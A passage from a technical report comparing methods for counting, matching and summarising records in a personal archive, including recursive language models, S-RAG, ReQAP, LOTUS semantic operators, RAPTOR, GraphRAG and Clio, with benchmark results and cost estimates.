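On Oolong, the calls on slices account for the whole gain. Without them, the code could only approximate the labels from keywords, and it scored lower than direct reading. An agent that read the text in pieces and summarised as it went scored 46, hardly better than direct reading.

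Finding duplicates can also require comparing pairs, as the pairwise task does. Deciding which of the 300 records in the example archive describe the same meal could require comparing 44,850 pairs, although dates would rule out most of them. GPT-5 scored practically zero on the pairwise task when it read the text directly, even when the text was fairly short.

The cost of an RLM run varied widely. The typical run cost less than direct reading, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. The method also depends on how well the model writes code. Qwen3-Coder (2025), an open model that made more programming errors, scored 48 on Oolong with one level of calls and 26 with two.

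Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, went further and gave each part of the text to a full agent that can open files and run its own code. They tested this system on 199 Oolong-synth questions with between 1,000 and 4 million tokens of text. With GPT-5, it scored 81%. They compare this with an earlier paper's GPT-5 scores of 59% for reading directly, 64% for an RLM and 72% for a single coding agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), their system scored 90%.

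The system was still weakest at counting. With GPT-5 it scored 69% on questions with a numeric answer and at least 86% on questions asking for a label, a user or a comparison, partly because the 0.75 rule deducts points even for small errors. At 4 million tokens, more than the example archive contains, the overall score was 67% with GPT-5 and 77% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each on about 15 questions. Lumer and Paul did not measure the cost.

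### Models from the second half of 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol became OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 50 Oolong-synth questions with 128,000 tokens of text.

| How GPT-5.6 Sol handled the text | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 64% | $0.69 |
| Searching by meaning (ReAct) | 70% | $0.75 |
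| Coding agent (OpenCode) | 74% | $2.08 |
| RLM | 78% | $3.70 |
| Simpler coding agent (mini-swe-agent) | 86% | $0.22 |

Direct reading now scores higher than GPT-5's 46, but only about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 62 from the year before, allowing for the different samples of questions. The larger change is that a simple coding agent, which works by typing commands, now scores much higher than direct reading at a third of the cost.

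The advantage of code disappears on some harder tasks. Pham and colleagues built one that resembles searching a personal archive. The system receives about 120,000 tokens of varied documents about 160 people and must name the five who meet several conditions. The evidence is scattered and indirect, so a condition such as "enjoys fruit" may have to be inferred from a mention that someone is fond of watermelon. An answer counts only if it names exactly those five. GPT-5.6 Sol got 58% right by reading directly, 44% as an RLM and 42% with mini-swe-agent. The best result was 66%, from GLM-5.3 with mini-swe-agent, although GLM-5.3 got none right by reading directly.

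Another task was to find 15 memos that contradict facts in other memos. Mini-swe-agent raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 44% to 100% by collecting the facts in a table and checking them with a script. The RLM reached 92% but cost twelve times as much as mini-swe-agent. So code helps most when the model can first turn the text into clean facts. Counting meals probably falls between these two tasks, since many calendar entries are easy to turn into facts and many chat messages are not.

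Even a small model can be trained to divide the work. Sandlund (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, to split a document in half repeatedly, pass the halves to copies of itself, and add up their tallies. If a slice ended in the middle of a record, the copy reading that slice continued to the end of the record, so no record was missed or counted twice. Each copy could hold only 8,000 tokens, yet on Oolong-synth at 320,000 tokens the system scored 47%, against 48% for GPT-5.4 with the full text. At 10,000 tokens the system had scored 61%. Its score fell with length partly because the copies mislabelled some items and made mistakes when merging tallies, and these errors add up in longer documents. On counting questions it scored between 40% and 45% at every length.

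Reading everything also becomes expensive when someone asks several questions. At the price Pham and colleagues report for direct reading, the example archive's three million tokens would cost about $16 to read for each question. Most of that work would be the same each time, which is a reason to save the model's judgements in a table and query the table instead.

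## Can the records be turned into a table and queried?

If each of the 200 meals in the example archive had its own row in a table, with columns for the date, the place and the friends who came, a database could answer the question about friends almost instantly. It would count the rows to answer "how often?" and count the rows for each friend to answer "with whom most?" SQL, the standard language for querying tables, can express both requests, and the database counts exactly however large the table is. Errors can still enter when a model fills in the table or translates the question into SQL.

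Some records already have usable fields. A calendar entry has a start and an end time, so a few lines of code can find the week with the most events. *Answering is Easy—When You Have the Data*, an article by the developer of the personal database Superego, reports that AI assistants connected to a calendar have trouble with this question because they receive only fragments of the data. Superego copies the whole calendar and lets the model run code on it. The developer is promoting his own product, but his explanation fits what happens when a search returns only its top results.

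The fields don't show whether "Ana, 7pm" was a meal, though, so a model still has to read the text. It can do this before anyone asks a question, or afterwards, when it's clear what to look for.

### Extracting the fields in advance

Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, built a system called S-RAG that creates the table in advance. It works in four steps:

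1. A language model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes a schema, which lists the columns with the type and meaning of each. For hotel pages, the columns might include the name, the city and the guest rating.
2. The model reads every document and fills in one row for each. Ordinary code checks that each value has the right type, for example that a rating is a number.
3. When a user asks a question, the model translates it into SQL. It sees the schema and a summary of each column, such as the highest and lowest number or a list of the cities.
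4. The database runs the SQL, and the model writes an answer from the result.

None of the test data was personal. Hotels has 350 invented hotel pages, World Cup has 22 Wikipedia pages about football tournaments, and FinanceBench has company financial reports. The table shows how often a model judge accepted answers to aggregate questions as correct. S-RAG used GPT-4o (2024) to write its answers, while ordinary RAG and the long-context method used o3 (2025), a stronger reasoning model.

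| Method | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-RAG with a hand-made schema | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| S-RAG with an inferred schema | 52% | 77% | 23% |
| Ordinary RAG | 33% | 68% | 60% |
| Reading as much as fits in the context window | 47% | 44% | 4% |
| OpenAI's file search | 18% | 57% | 59% |

The Hotels column is the most relevant to a personal archive, because no model could have memorised the invented pages. On World Cup, o3 got 71% right without seeing any documents, so the 68% for ordinary RAG may come more from memory than from the search.

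One World Cup question asked for the average number of goals per tournament. Ordinary RAG retrieved figures for 13 of the 22 tournaments, added them up correctly and answered 133.8. S-RAG gave the true average, 123.64. If the 13 figures were right, the nine missing tournaments averaged 109 goals. Missing records can make an average too high or too low, but they can only make a count too low.

The gap between the two S-RAG rows comes from the schema. The hand-made schema contains every column the test questions require. Koshorek and colleagues needed only a few hours to make it, but they knew the questions. The inferred schemas lacked some columns and described others too vaguely. In FinanceBench, the description of capital expenditure didn't specify a unit, so the model stored both one million and one billion as 1. A type check can't catch this, because 1 is a valid number. In a personal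 archive, the same mistake could cause a query to add euros to pounds, or minutes to hours.

Current models can fill in fixed fields accurately. The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark tests whether models can extract shifts and staff details from images of nurses' duty rosters, and in late 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 96 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95. But a run can still fail completely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 95 in one run and 1.4 in another in the same week, so it is worth checking the table before relying on it.

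S-RAG's design doesn't suit a personal archive well, even with perfect extraction. It assumes that every document describes the same kind of thing, such as a hotel, but an archive mixes dinners with invoices and song lists. It also creates one row per document, so the database would count records instead of dinners.

Another difficulty is that S-RAG leaves out lists, such as the friends at a meal, to keep the SQL simple. The instructions tell the model to use yes-or-no columns instead, which would mean one column for Ana, another for Ben, and so on for every friend named in the model's input. A sample of 12 records is also small for a varied archive. If one record in forty mentions a meal with a friend, a random sample of 12 contains no such record about three times in four. A sample question about meals could make up for this, but only if the user thought of it before the system processed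 the archive.

### Planning for each question

Christmann and Weikum designed their system, ReQAP, specifically for personal archives. It leaves the records as they are until somebody asks a question, and then builds a plan out of small operations such as searching, extracting a value, filtering, joining two lists and counting. To build the plan, a language model breaks the question into simpler questions until each one needs only a search. For "How often did I eat Italian food after playing football?", it proceeds as follows:

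1. "How often" requires a list of all the occasions, followed by a count.
2. Each occasion combines a football game with an Italian meal, so the plan needs a list of each, joined by time.
3. For the games, the system has to search for "I played football" and extract the time of each game.
4. For the meals, it has to search for meals, extract the cuisine of each, keep only the Italian ones, and extract their times.

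The system then runs the plan in the opposite order, beginning with the searches. Suppose the archive contains a workout log of a football game one Saturday, a calendar entry for the same game, and an email about dinner that evening which mentions a pizza oven. The first search finds the log and the calendar entry and merges them into one game. The second finds the email, and a small language model fills in "Italian" as the cuisine. The join pairs the game with the dinner, and the count goes up by one.

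ReQAP's search first keeps every record whose score exceeds a low threshold, rather than a fixed number k. It then looks for groups of records that share a feature, such as all songs or all calendar entries titled "Team meeting". A small model trained for this task accepts or rejects a whole group at once where it can. For a question about food, it can reject tens of thousands of songs in one decision. A similar model judges the remaining records one at a time.

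The join also needs a time limit on "after", such as the same day. Otherwise, a game in March will match every Italian meal until December. ReQAP's join returns every pair that meets the condition, which can cause double counting. If somebody plays two games on a Saturday and then eats one pizza, the join returns two pairs, and a plan that counts pairs reports two meals.

The planning model receives only the question, not the records. A user could therefore run a large planning model in the cloud and keep the archive on their own laptop, as long as the questions aren't sensitive. In Christmann and Weikum's timing test, half of the questions took less than 3.6 seconds, but the average was 12 seconds.

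### Merging duplicate mentions

ReQAP merges two search results whenever their times overlap. The merged record keeps all the fields of both and runs from the earlier start to the later end. *The ReQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025) gives an example in which a calendar entry and a social media post describe the same yoga session. The system counts the session once, and the user can click through both records.

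This rule is sensible for meals, since nobody eats two dinners at the same time, but it can split one meal into two or merge several into one. In the example archive, the message about the bill dates from the morning after the meal. Unless the system works out that "last night" means the evening before, the times don't overlap and it counts the dinner twice. If a calendar entry reads "Ana visiting" and runs from Friday to Sunday, it overlaps with three separate meals with Ana, and all three could merge into one if the search returns the entry along with them.

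Merged records can also contradict each other. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) describes a test with five sources about the same 30 days of an invented person's life: a profile, a planner, the person's own daily reports and two kinds of log. The profile may be out of date, the plans are sometimes optimistic, the daily reports can be biased, and the logs have gaps. A system may skip a question when it can't decide which source to believe. If the calendar lists dinner with Ana and Ben, and a message the next day thanks only Ana for coming, merging the two records gives the right number of dinners but doesn't settle whether Ben was there, which may affect the answer to "with whom most?"

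### Scores on invented people

To test ReQAP, Christmann and Weikum built PerQA, a benchmark with 20 invented people, about 40,000 records for each, and about 3,500 questions. Colleagues filled in questionnaires about the people's families, jobs and tastes. Programs then generated structured events, such as a lunch with a date, place and guest list, and a language model rewrote many of them as emails, calendar entries and posts. The reference answers come from SQL queries on the structured events, which the tested systems don't see. Christmann and Weikum checked 100 of these answers by hand and found that 97 were right.

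The table gives scores for the six people in the test portion. The small model has one billion parameters, runs on a laptop, and was trained for each method.

| Method | GPT-4o, exact | GPT-4o, within 10% | Small model, exact | Small model, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 14.9% | 20% | 2.9% | 6% |
| Generated SQL | 31.9% | 44% | 31.5% | 47% |
| ReQAP | 38.6% | 52% | 38.0% | 53% |

RAG did badly even though it passed up to 100 records to GPT-4o. Generated SQL came much closer to ReQAP, probably because most of the records in PerQA are songs with tidy fields for title and artist. SQL can answer "which artist did I listen to most?" from those fields alone. Scores on PerQA may therefore be a little higher than they would be for someone whose questions mostly concern emails and chats.

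The planner matters surprisingly little here, since a model that fits on a laptop scored as well as GPT-4o. How the system reads the records matters more. On the development set, the small version of ReQAP scored 39.6%. The score fell to 26.9% when the system kept everything the first search found, and to 13.8% when it could use only existing fields and extract nothing from text. Planning the whole question in one step lowered the score by only four points.

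Scores also varied by type of question. With GPT-4o, ReQAP correctly answered 53% of ordering questions, such as which song somebody played most on a trip, but 30% of questions that required a total or other aggregate and 24% of those that required a join. Christmann and Weikum examined 50 wrong answers and traced 25 to the plan, 14 to the search and 11 to the extraction of values. Sometimes a few wrongly included or missing records were enough to make an answer wrong.

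ReQAP did worse than RAG on a set of simpler questions adapted from an older benchmark, TimelineQA. With Llama 3.3, ReQAP scored 29% and RAG 37%. PerQA has no questions whose correct answer is zero, because Christmann and Weikum removed them as unnatural. But people do ask whether they have ever done something, and a system that tends to include irrelevant records will do badly when the right answer is "never".

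Scores for newer models are missing. *The ReQAP Method*, the project page of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, still listed only the 2025 results in August 2026. The abstract of *PerQA* (2026), a June conference paper that presents the benchmark again, mentions the benchmark's difficulty and the progress of "smart designs" but gives no scores. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would very likely write better plans.

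### Students and their own data

The 20 students who wrote questions about their own data also ran ReQAP on their laptops, using exports from services such as Google, Spotify and Netflix. Each wrote about 100 questions and picked 20 that their data could answer. They judged about 28% of the answers fully correct and 41% almost correct. The second figure probably includes the first, because the corresponding figures for questions taken from PerQA, 45% and 60%, add up to more than 100%. If so, about 59% of the answers to the students' own questions were wrong.

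Real data can't be the whole explanation, because the system did better on the PerQA questions than on the students' own questions on the same laptops. Nearly all of the students' questions matched PerQA questions in structure, though. The students also used an early version of the system with a weaker planning model, and Christmann and Weikum think the later version might have done better.

In one failure, a student asked for their most expensive purchase. The system had the right answer among its top few results, but it had also accepted a mailing-list email advertising a flat for €730 a month. Because €730 was the highest amount, the system gave the rent as the most expensive purchase, whereas the same mistake would have raised a count by only one.

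Christmann and Weikum asked the students how certain they were when judging each answer right or wrong, and the average was 8.6 out of 10. The interface shows the records behind an answer, so a student could easily spot the advert for the flat. A purchase that the search never found is much harder to notice. The students' certainty may be justified for wrong answers that look wrong, but nobody compared their verdicts with a complete list of their records to see whether they had overlooked missing ones.

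### A judgement on every record

A system can also avoid searching altogether and put the same question to a model about every record. *Semantic Operators* (2024) turns this into a general method and implements it in LOTUS, an open-source system. A semantic operator resembles an ordinary database operation, except that its condition is a sentence in ordinary language and a model decides whether a record meets it. For a set of records T, a condition c and a model M, a semantic filter returns

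{t in T : M(t, c) = yes}.

The filter calls the model once for each record, so checking the condition "this record mentions a meal with a friend" takes 12,000 calls on the example archive. A semantic join calls the model once for each pair of records from two tables, with a condition such as "these two records describe the same meal". Semantic grouping sorts records into categories. Semantic aggregation combines a few records at a time into partial answers, then combines those until only one is left. This is useful for writing a summary, but ordinary code is better for a count because it adds without mistakes.

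Calling a model for every record used to be too expensive for most people. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) reproduces estimates from 2022 that a database query over Wikipedia cost $0.000026 and running a commercial model over it cost $300,000. Prices have since fallen a great deal. LOTUS lowers the cost further by using cheaper models for some of the work. It offers a statistical guarantee that the results stay close to those of the full procedure, but not that they are correct.

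Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, measured how accurate such filters are. They used public data on subjects such as sport, food and films, and gave the models tables averaging 139 rows. Each model either judged one row at a time or saw the whole table at once.

| Model (all 2025) | Rows shown | Precision | Recall | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
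| GPT-5 | One at a time | 94% | 95% | $0.025 |
| GPT-5 | All together | 95% | 96% | $0.005 |
| Qwen3-Max | One at a time | 92% | 96% | $0.026 |
| Qwen3-Max | All together | 95% | 91% | $0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One at a time | 93% | 96% | $0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All together | 85% | 88% | $0.009 |

At the same cost per record, judging 12,000 records one at a time would cost about $2 with GPT-5 and $7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The real cost would be higher because an email is usually longer than a table row.

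Showing a model everything at once is cheaper but stops working on large tables. Su and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick out football players born after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Its output became malformed at some point between 2,000 and 10,000 rows, although the text was well within its context window. Given one row at a time, it made no mistakes before reaching the 30-minute time limit. Batches of fewer than 100 rows worked about as well, and Su and colleagues suggest 50 as a good compromise. But 50 of their rows come to only about 1,000 tokens, the length of four average records in the example archive, so a sensible batch of emails may be much smaller.

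### Filtering the example archive

Precision of 94% sounds good enough for a count, but it doesn't carry over to an archive in which relevant records are rare.

Suppose a filter has 90% recall and wrongly accepts 2% of the irrelevant records. The example archive has 300 relevant records and 11,700 others, so the filter flags

0.90 × 300 + 0.02 × 11,700 = 270 + 234 = 504 records.

Only 270 of the 504 records the filter accepts are relevant, a precision of 54%. The other 234 might be recipe newsletters, restaurant adverts, dinners with clients, or plans that fell through. To reach 94% precision with the same recall, the filter could wrongly accept only about 17 of the 11,700 irrelevant records, or one in 680.

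Merging doesn't remove these errors. If the 30 missed records fall at random, the 270 correct ones still cover about 187 of the 200 meals, because many meals have more than one record. But each of the 234 wrong records may look like a separate meal. In the worst case, the system reports about 421 meals, more than twice the true number, even though its filter classified about 98% of the records correctly.

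The cheapest improvement is to filter by date first. The year in question has 2,400 records, of which 2,100 are irrelevant, and the model wrongly accepts 42 of those. It now flags 312 records, of which 270 are right, so precision rises to 87%. The model is no better at judging each record than before, but ordinary code has removed most of the irrelevant records it could wrongly accept and cut the cost by four-fifths. The date range should include a margin of a few weeks, since somebody may write in January about a dinner on New Year's Eve.

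Running the filter a second time on the flagged records helps less than it might seem, because a model that once mistook a client for a friend will probably do so again. If the two runs made independent mistakes, the second would reject nearly all the wrong records, though it would also lose another 27 right ones. Kang warns that models make errors silently, and that the errors can be correlated with what somebody wants to study, as when a program fails to detect cars in bad weather. A filter that often misreads slang would miss more meals with the friend who plans everything by chat, and so distort the ranking as well as the count. Checking a random sample of the records by hand can correct a total for such errors.

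### Matching records

A semantic join can also find duplicates by asking a model which records describe the same meal. LOTUS's reference procedure compares one pair at a time, because models often do worse with long inputs. Su and colleagues found that comparing pairs in isolation can work poorly. A model given only "Jon Moeller" and "Jon R. Moeller" may treat them as different people because of the middle initial. Given the whole list, it can match them because no other entry comes close.

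In their tests of whether rows in two tables referred to the same thing, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 83% when given isolated pairs of rows and 96% when given both tables at once, at less than a tenth of the cost. Qwen3-Max did worse with whole tables, scoring 74% compared with 86% on pairs. The most dependable method was to compare one row with all the rows of the other table, which gave between 92% and 94% for all three models. For the meals, a system could likewise show the model each record next to all the others from the same few days. This would catch the message from the morning after, which ReQAP's rule about overlapping times can miss.

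### Who writes the plan

A semantic filter is only one step, and a question like the one about football needs several in the right order. Su and colleagues tested complete systems on 60 questions that each required two or three semantic operators. They counted an answer as correct only if the resulting table matched the expected one exactly.

Three of the systems had a language model write the plan. With GPT-5, they got 0%, 3% and 13% of the questions right. These scores are low partly because two of the three systems can handle only one table at a time, which prevented them from answering two-thirds of the questions. SUQL, which scored highest, accepts several tables, and two-thirds of its failures came from errors in the logic of its plans.

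Experts wrote the plans for the other systems by hand. With these plans and GPT-5, existing systems, including LOTUS, got between 13% and 55% right. Su and colleagues combined the best version of each operator into a system that got 87% right, and all its remaining errors came from the model's judgements about the data.

These planners are older than the coding agents of late 2026, which can run a plan, look at the result and try again. Still, half of ReQAP's errors on PerQA also came from the plan, so the plan is worth reading before anyone trusts the number. If the system described its steps in plain language, most people could spot a plan that counts records instead of meals or forgets to limit the year. Someone who wants the same count every year could check the plan once and reuse it.

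## How are themes across thousands of records summarised?

To answer "What did I worry about last year?", a system has to read the records, identify the recurring worries and describe them. Filtering and counting alone aren't enough, because the user is asking what the worries were. The example archive's records from that year fit into a context window of one million tokens, but the whole archive doesn't. Many systems therefore summarise in stages or sort the records into groups first.

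### Summarising in layers

The simplest method is to split the records into batches, have a model summarise each batch, and then have it summarise the summaries. Unlike in top-k retrieval, the model reads every record. But anything left out of the batch summaries will also be missing from the final answer.

Suppose a system splits the year's 2,400 records, in date order, into 48 batches of 50, so each batch covers about a week. The user's father was ill all year, and 120 records express worry about him, or two or three per batch. The user also moved house in the spring, and 40 records from one fortnight express worry about the move, about 20 in each of two batches.

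Suppose also that a batch summary has room only for topics with at least six records. The move easily qualifies in both its batches. The father qualifies in only about two of the 48, where six or more records about him happen to fall together. Each worry therefore appears in about two of the 48 summaries given to the model that writes the final answer, even though the worry about the father has three times as many records and lasted all year. If the records about him were spread perfectly evenly, no batch summary would mention him.

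A system can reduce this loss by having the model list every worry in a batch, including those that appear in only one record. It can also batch the records by subject instead of date, so that the 120 records about the father would dominate a few batches.

### RAPTOR's tree of summaries

RAPTOR groups by subject. Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, point out that earlier layered methods capture broad themes but can miss details, and that methods which summarise neighbouring passages can overlook connections between distant ones. Their system works as follows:

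1. It splits the text into passages of about 100 tokens, without breaking sentences, and computes a vector for each.
2. It groups passages with similar vectors. A passage can belong to several groups, so a message about the father's hospital bill could count towards both health and money.
3. A language model summarises each group.
4. The system computes vectors for the summaries, groups those, and summarises again, until no further grouping is possible.

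Nobody tells RAPTOR how many groups to form. It picks the number that minimises

BIC = p ln(N) − 2 ln(L),

where N is the number of passages, p is the number of parameters needed to describe the groups, and L measures how well the groups fit the vectors. More groups always fit better, but each adds parameters, so the formula stops the system from splitting endlessly. It is a statistical rule, and it may well draw the line between "health" and "family" somewhere the user wouldn't.

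To answer a question, RAPTOR compares it with every passage and every summary at once and returns the best matches, up to 2,000 tokens (about 20 items). A broad question can match a high-level summary, and a narrow one can match an original passage. But this is still top-k retrieval, so a summary that reads "hospital appointments and test results" might score poorly against a question about worries and be left out.

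Sarthi and colleagues tested RAPTOR on books, film scripts, research papers and shorter passages, using questions with known answers. With GPT-4 (2023), it beat the previous best score on one of these tests by 20 percentage points. That is good evidence that summaries help with a long document, but little evidence that they help find themes across thousands of unrelated emails. About 4% of the summaries checked contained minor invented details.

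### GraphRAG's communities

Microsoft's GraphRAG groups people, places and things instead of passages. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed it for questions such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads the text in chunks and lists the entities in each, such as people, places and organisations, with a short description. It also lists the relationships between them and, optionally, factual claims about them.
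2. The system merges entities with identical names and joins related ones with links, which produces a graph. A relationship that the model extracts several times gets a heavier link.
3. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked entities, and divides those into smaller communities.
4. A model summarises each community. It starts with the most connected entities and stops adding material when its context is full. Summaries of large communities draw on those of the smaller ones inside them.
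5. When a user asks a question, the system shuffles the summaries, splits them into chunks, and has a model write a partial answer from each chunk, with a score from 0 to 100 for how helpful it is. Answers that score 0 are dropped.
6. The system adds the remaining partial answers to a new context, highest score first, until it is full. A model then writes the final answer from them.

In the example archive, the father, his consultant and the hospital would probably form one community, and its summary would bring together records from all twelve months, which the date-ordered batches couldn't do.

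But a theme can still be lost at several points. The standard instructions extract named entities, so a worry such as sleeping badly, which has no name, may never enter the graph. Named entities can be missed too. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, built similar graphs with GPT-4o mini (2024) and found that they contained only about two-thirds of the entities that the test questions asked for. A community's less connected entities may not fit into its summary, and a partial answer with a low score may not fit into the final context. Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, report that communities of only two entities usually get low scores and are often left out for this reason.

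The communities can also change from one run to the next. Leiden looks for the division with the highest modularity, a measure of how many more links fall inside the groups than chance would predict. Hossain and Sarıyüce prove that when most entities have few links, a huge number of different divisions score almost equally well. If s entities have at most d links each, then

number of near-best divisions ≥ 2^(s/(d + 1)).

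One of their graphs, built from news articles, has 10,655 entities and 15,368 links. If 2,000 of the entities had just one link, at least 2^1000 ways of dividing the graph would score within 0.0002 of the best. The proof works by moving barely connected entities between groups, so it doesn't show that a large theme would disappear on a second run. But a minor theme could easily end up in a different summary, and an archive contains many people and places that appear only once.

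Hossain and Sarıyüce propose a method that always gives the same groups. It repeatedly removes the entities with the fewest links, leaving denser and denser cores. They compared several versions of it with standard GraphRAG on different collections and criteria, using models as judges. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, their versions won more questions than they lost in 70–75% of comparisons, though most win rates were only between 45% and 60%. With GPT-5 mini (2025), they came out ahead in only 20 of 36 comparisons, so the main gain for users of newer models is repeatability.

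### GraphRAG's original test

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on podcast interviews with technology leaders (about a million tokens) and news articles (1.7 million tokens), neither of which is a personal archive. They gave a language model a short description of each collection and had it invent five kinds of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, for a total of 125 questions per collection. One question was how the podcast guests viewed the effect of privacy laws on technology.

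Since these questions have no reference answers, a language model compared two systems' answers at a time and picked a winner on each of four criteria. It repeated each comparison five times. Comprehensiveness measured how fully an answer covered the question, diversity how varied its perspectives were, and empowerment how well it helped a reader reach an informed judgement. Directness served as a check, because long and varied answers were expected to lose on it.

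The table gives win rates from a 2024 comparison of GraphRAG with ordinary RAG and with layered summarising of the original text without a graph. The first two rows cover all the systems that read everything, with or without a graph, and the last two cover the graph summaries alone. GPT-4 Turbo (2023) built the graph.

| Winner and loser | Criterion | Podcasts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that read everything, against ordinary RAG | Comprehensiveness | 72–83% | 72–80% |
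| Systems that read everything, against ordinary RAG | Diversity | 75–82% | 62–71% |
| Graph summaries, against layers without a graph | Comprehensiveness | 57% | 64% |
| Graph summaries, against layers without a graph | Diversity | 57% | 60% |

Ordinary RAG won on directness, as expected, and the results on empowerment were mixed.

Edge and colleagues later added a check that didn't rely on the judge's preferences. They used a language model to break the answers into separate factual claims, then counted the claims. Answers from ordinary RAG averaged 25 to 27 claims, and those from all the other systems averaged 31 to 34. The graph summaries and the plain layers did not differ significantly. So the advantage over ordinary RAG seems to come mostly from reading the whole collection, which doesn't require a graph.

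The graph clearly reduces the amount of text processed for each question. For the podcasts, summarising in layers without a graph meant processing about a million tokens per question, while GraphRAG's top-level summaries came to about 27,000. Answers from those summaries still beat ordinary RAG on comprehensiveness 72% of the time. Building the podcast graph took almost five hours, so it is most useful to someone who asks many questions. Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG* describes a later version that costs 0.1% as much to prepare. In Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED*, that version beat ordinary RAG on every criterion and type of question, even when ordinary RAG had a million-token context window.

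Neither the judge nor the claim count could show whether an answer had found the right themes, so an answer with 34 claims could still leave out the subject that came up most often.

### Re-tests of GraphRAG

The original win rates also depend on a judge that can be swayed by irrelevant features, such as an answer's length or position. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two sets of answers from the same system, LightRAG, which also uses a graph. One set won 90% of the time because its answers were longer and always came first. In another check, a length difference of 25 tokens between answers of about 200 tokens produced a gap of more than 50 points.

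Zeng and colleagues compared three graph systems with ordinary RAG under stricter rules. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers rewrote the shorter answer to within about 10 words of the longer one's length, and ran the comparison 25 times. On a set of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG won 39% of comparisons with ordinary RAG, down from the 67% its developers had reported. Microsoft's GraphRAG stayed ahead of ordinary RAG, but by less than 8 points on average, and it used 326,200 tokens per question compared with ordinary RAG's 4,213.

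The questions had also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the original lead was due to bias. Zeng and colleagues wrote questions about particular entities, links and parts of the graph because they considered the earlier questions too vague. Ordinary RAG did worst on the broadest of the new questions, and the graph systems' advantage generally grew with the size of the collection. Both findings suggest GraphRAG would do better on a question about a whole year than these averages imply. GPT-4o mini (2024) produced all the answers and verdicts.

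Han and colleagues had judges compare GraphRAG's global search, which uses only high-level summaries, with ordinary RAG on meeting transcripts and stories. The table shows how often the global search won, averaged over both orders of presenting the two answers.

| Judge | Criterion | Meetings | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Comprehensiveness | 29% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | Diversity | 91% | 79% |
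| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Comprehensiveness | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Diversity | 57% | 54% |

With the stronger judge, the lead on diversity almost disappears, and ordinary RAG wins nearly every comparison on comprehensiveness. However, most of these questions concern a specific person or event, and high-level summaries leave out the details needed to answer them. The result is a good reason not to use a theme summary for a question like "What did the consultant say in May?", but it doesn't show which method is better for one like "What did I worry about?"

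Two other results from Han and colleagues matter more for themes. On questions about news articles, a version of GraphRAG that uses finer detail scored 71.2% and ordinary RAG 65.8%, but GraphRAG was given almost three times as much text. When Han and colleagues gave ordinary RAG as much text, it scored 71.0%. They also included questions that couldn't be answered from the articles. With Llama 3.1 8B (2024), ordinary RAG correctly identified 96% of these and the global search only 19%. If somebody asks "What did I worry about at work?" after a year without such worries, the global search might still list some.

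### Grouping first and describing afterwards

To find out whether a system recovers the right themes, a tester needs texts whose themes are known in advance. Anthropic ran such a test on Clio, which it built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in a short summary.
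2. The system computes a vector for each summary.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k groups, where the analyst chooses k.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, in several levels.

The question asked about each record in the first step largely determines which themes can emerge. A hospital letter about the father might be grouped with a reminder from the dentist if the question is "What is this record about?", but would be grouped with the late-night messages to a sister if the question is "What is the writer worried about, if anything?"

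Clio assigns every conversation to a group before a model describes the groups, so each theme has a list of members that a program can count. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each costs $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, processing the 12,000 records in the example archive would cost about $6, and probably less because they are shorter.

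For the main test, Claude generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, on topics from 20 known categories. Clio summarised and grouped them before it had the category names. Tamkin and colleagues then supplied the names and had Clio assign each group to a category. By this measure, 94% of the conversations were in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%, partly because some of its 18 categories overlapped.

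The 94% shows that Clio sorts well when it is given the right headings, but an archive's owner doesn't have those headings. When Clio had to invent its own, Tamkin and colleagues found most of the results sensible but didn't score them. However, Clio put many questions about geopolitics under a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

The test was also easier than an archive because its categories were large, averaging nearly 1,000 conversations each. Its results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a theme with only 20 records. Suppose a system sorts the year's 2,400 records into 20 themes with 94% accuracy, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the other themes. A theme with 120 records loses about 7 and gains about 7, so its count stays about right. A theme with 20 records loses about 1 and gains 7 or 8, so the system reports about 26.

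Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left some topics out, which would also be a problem for a family group chat. Among 5,904 conversations in 183 groups, an average of 3% didn't clearly belong where Clio had put them, though these misplacements were often subtle. This figure measures precision, whereas measuring recall would require looking for conversations that belonged to a theme but had been placed elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues note that several groups may describe the same behaviour. If the father's illness is split between "hospital visits" and "family news", neither count is the total. They also warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and isn't suited to finding rare ones.

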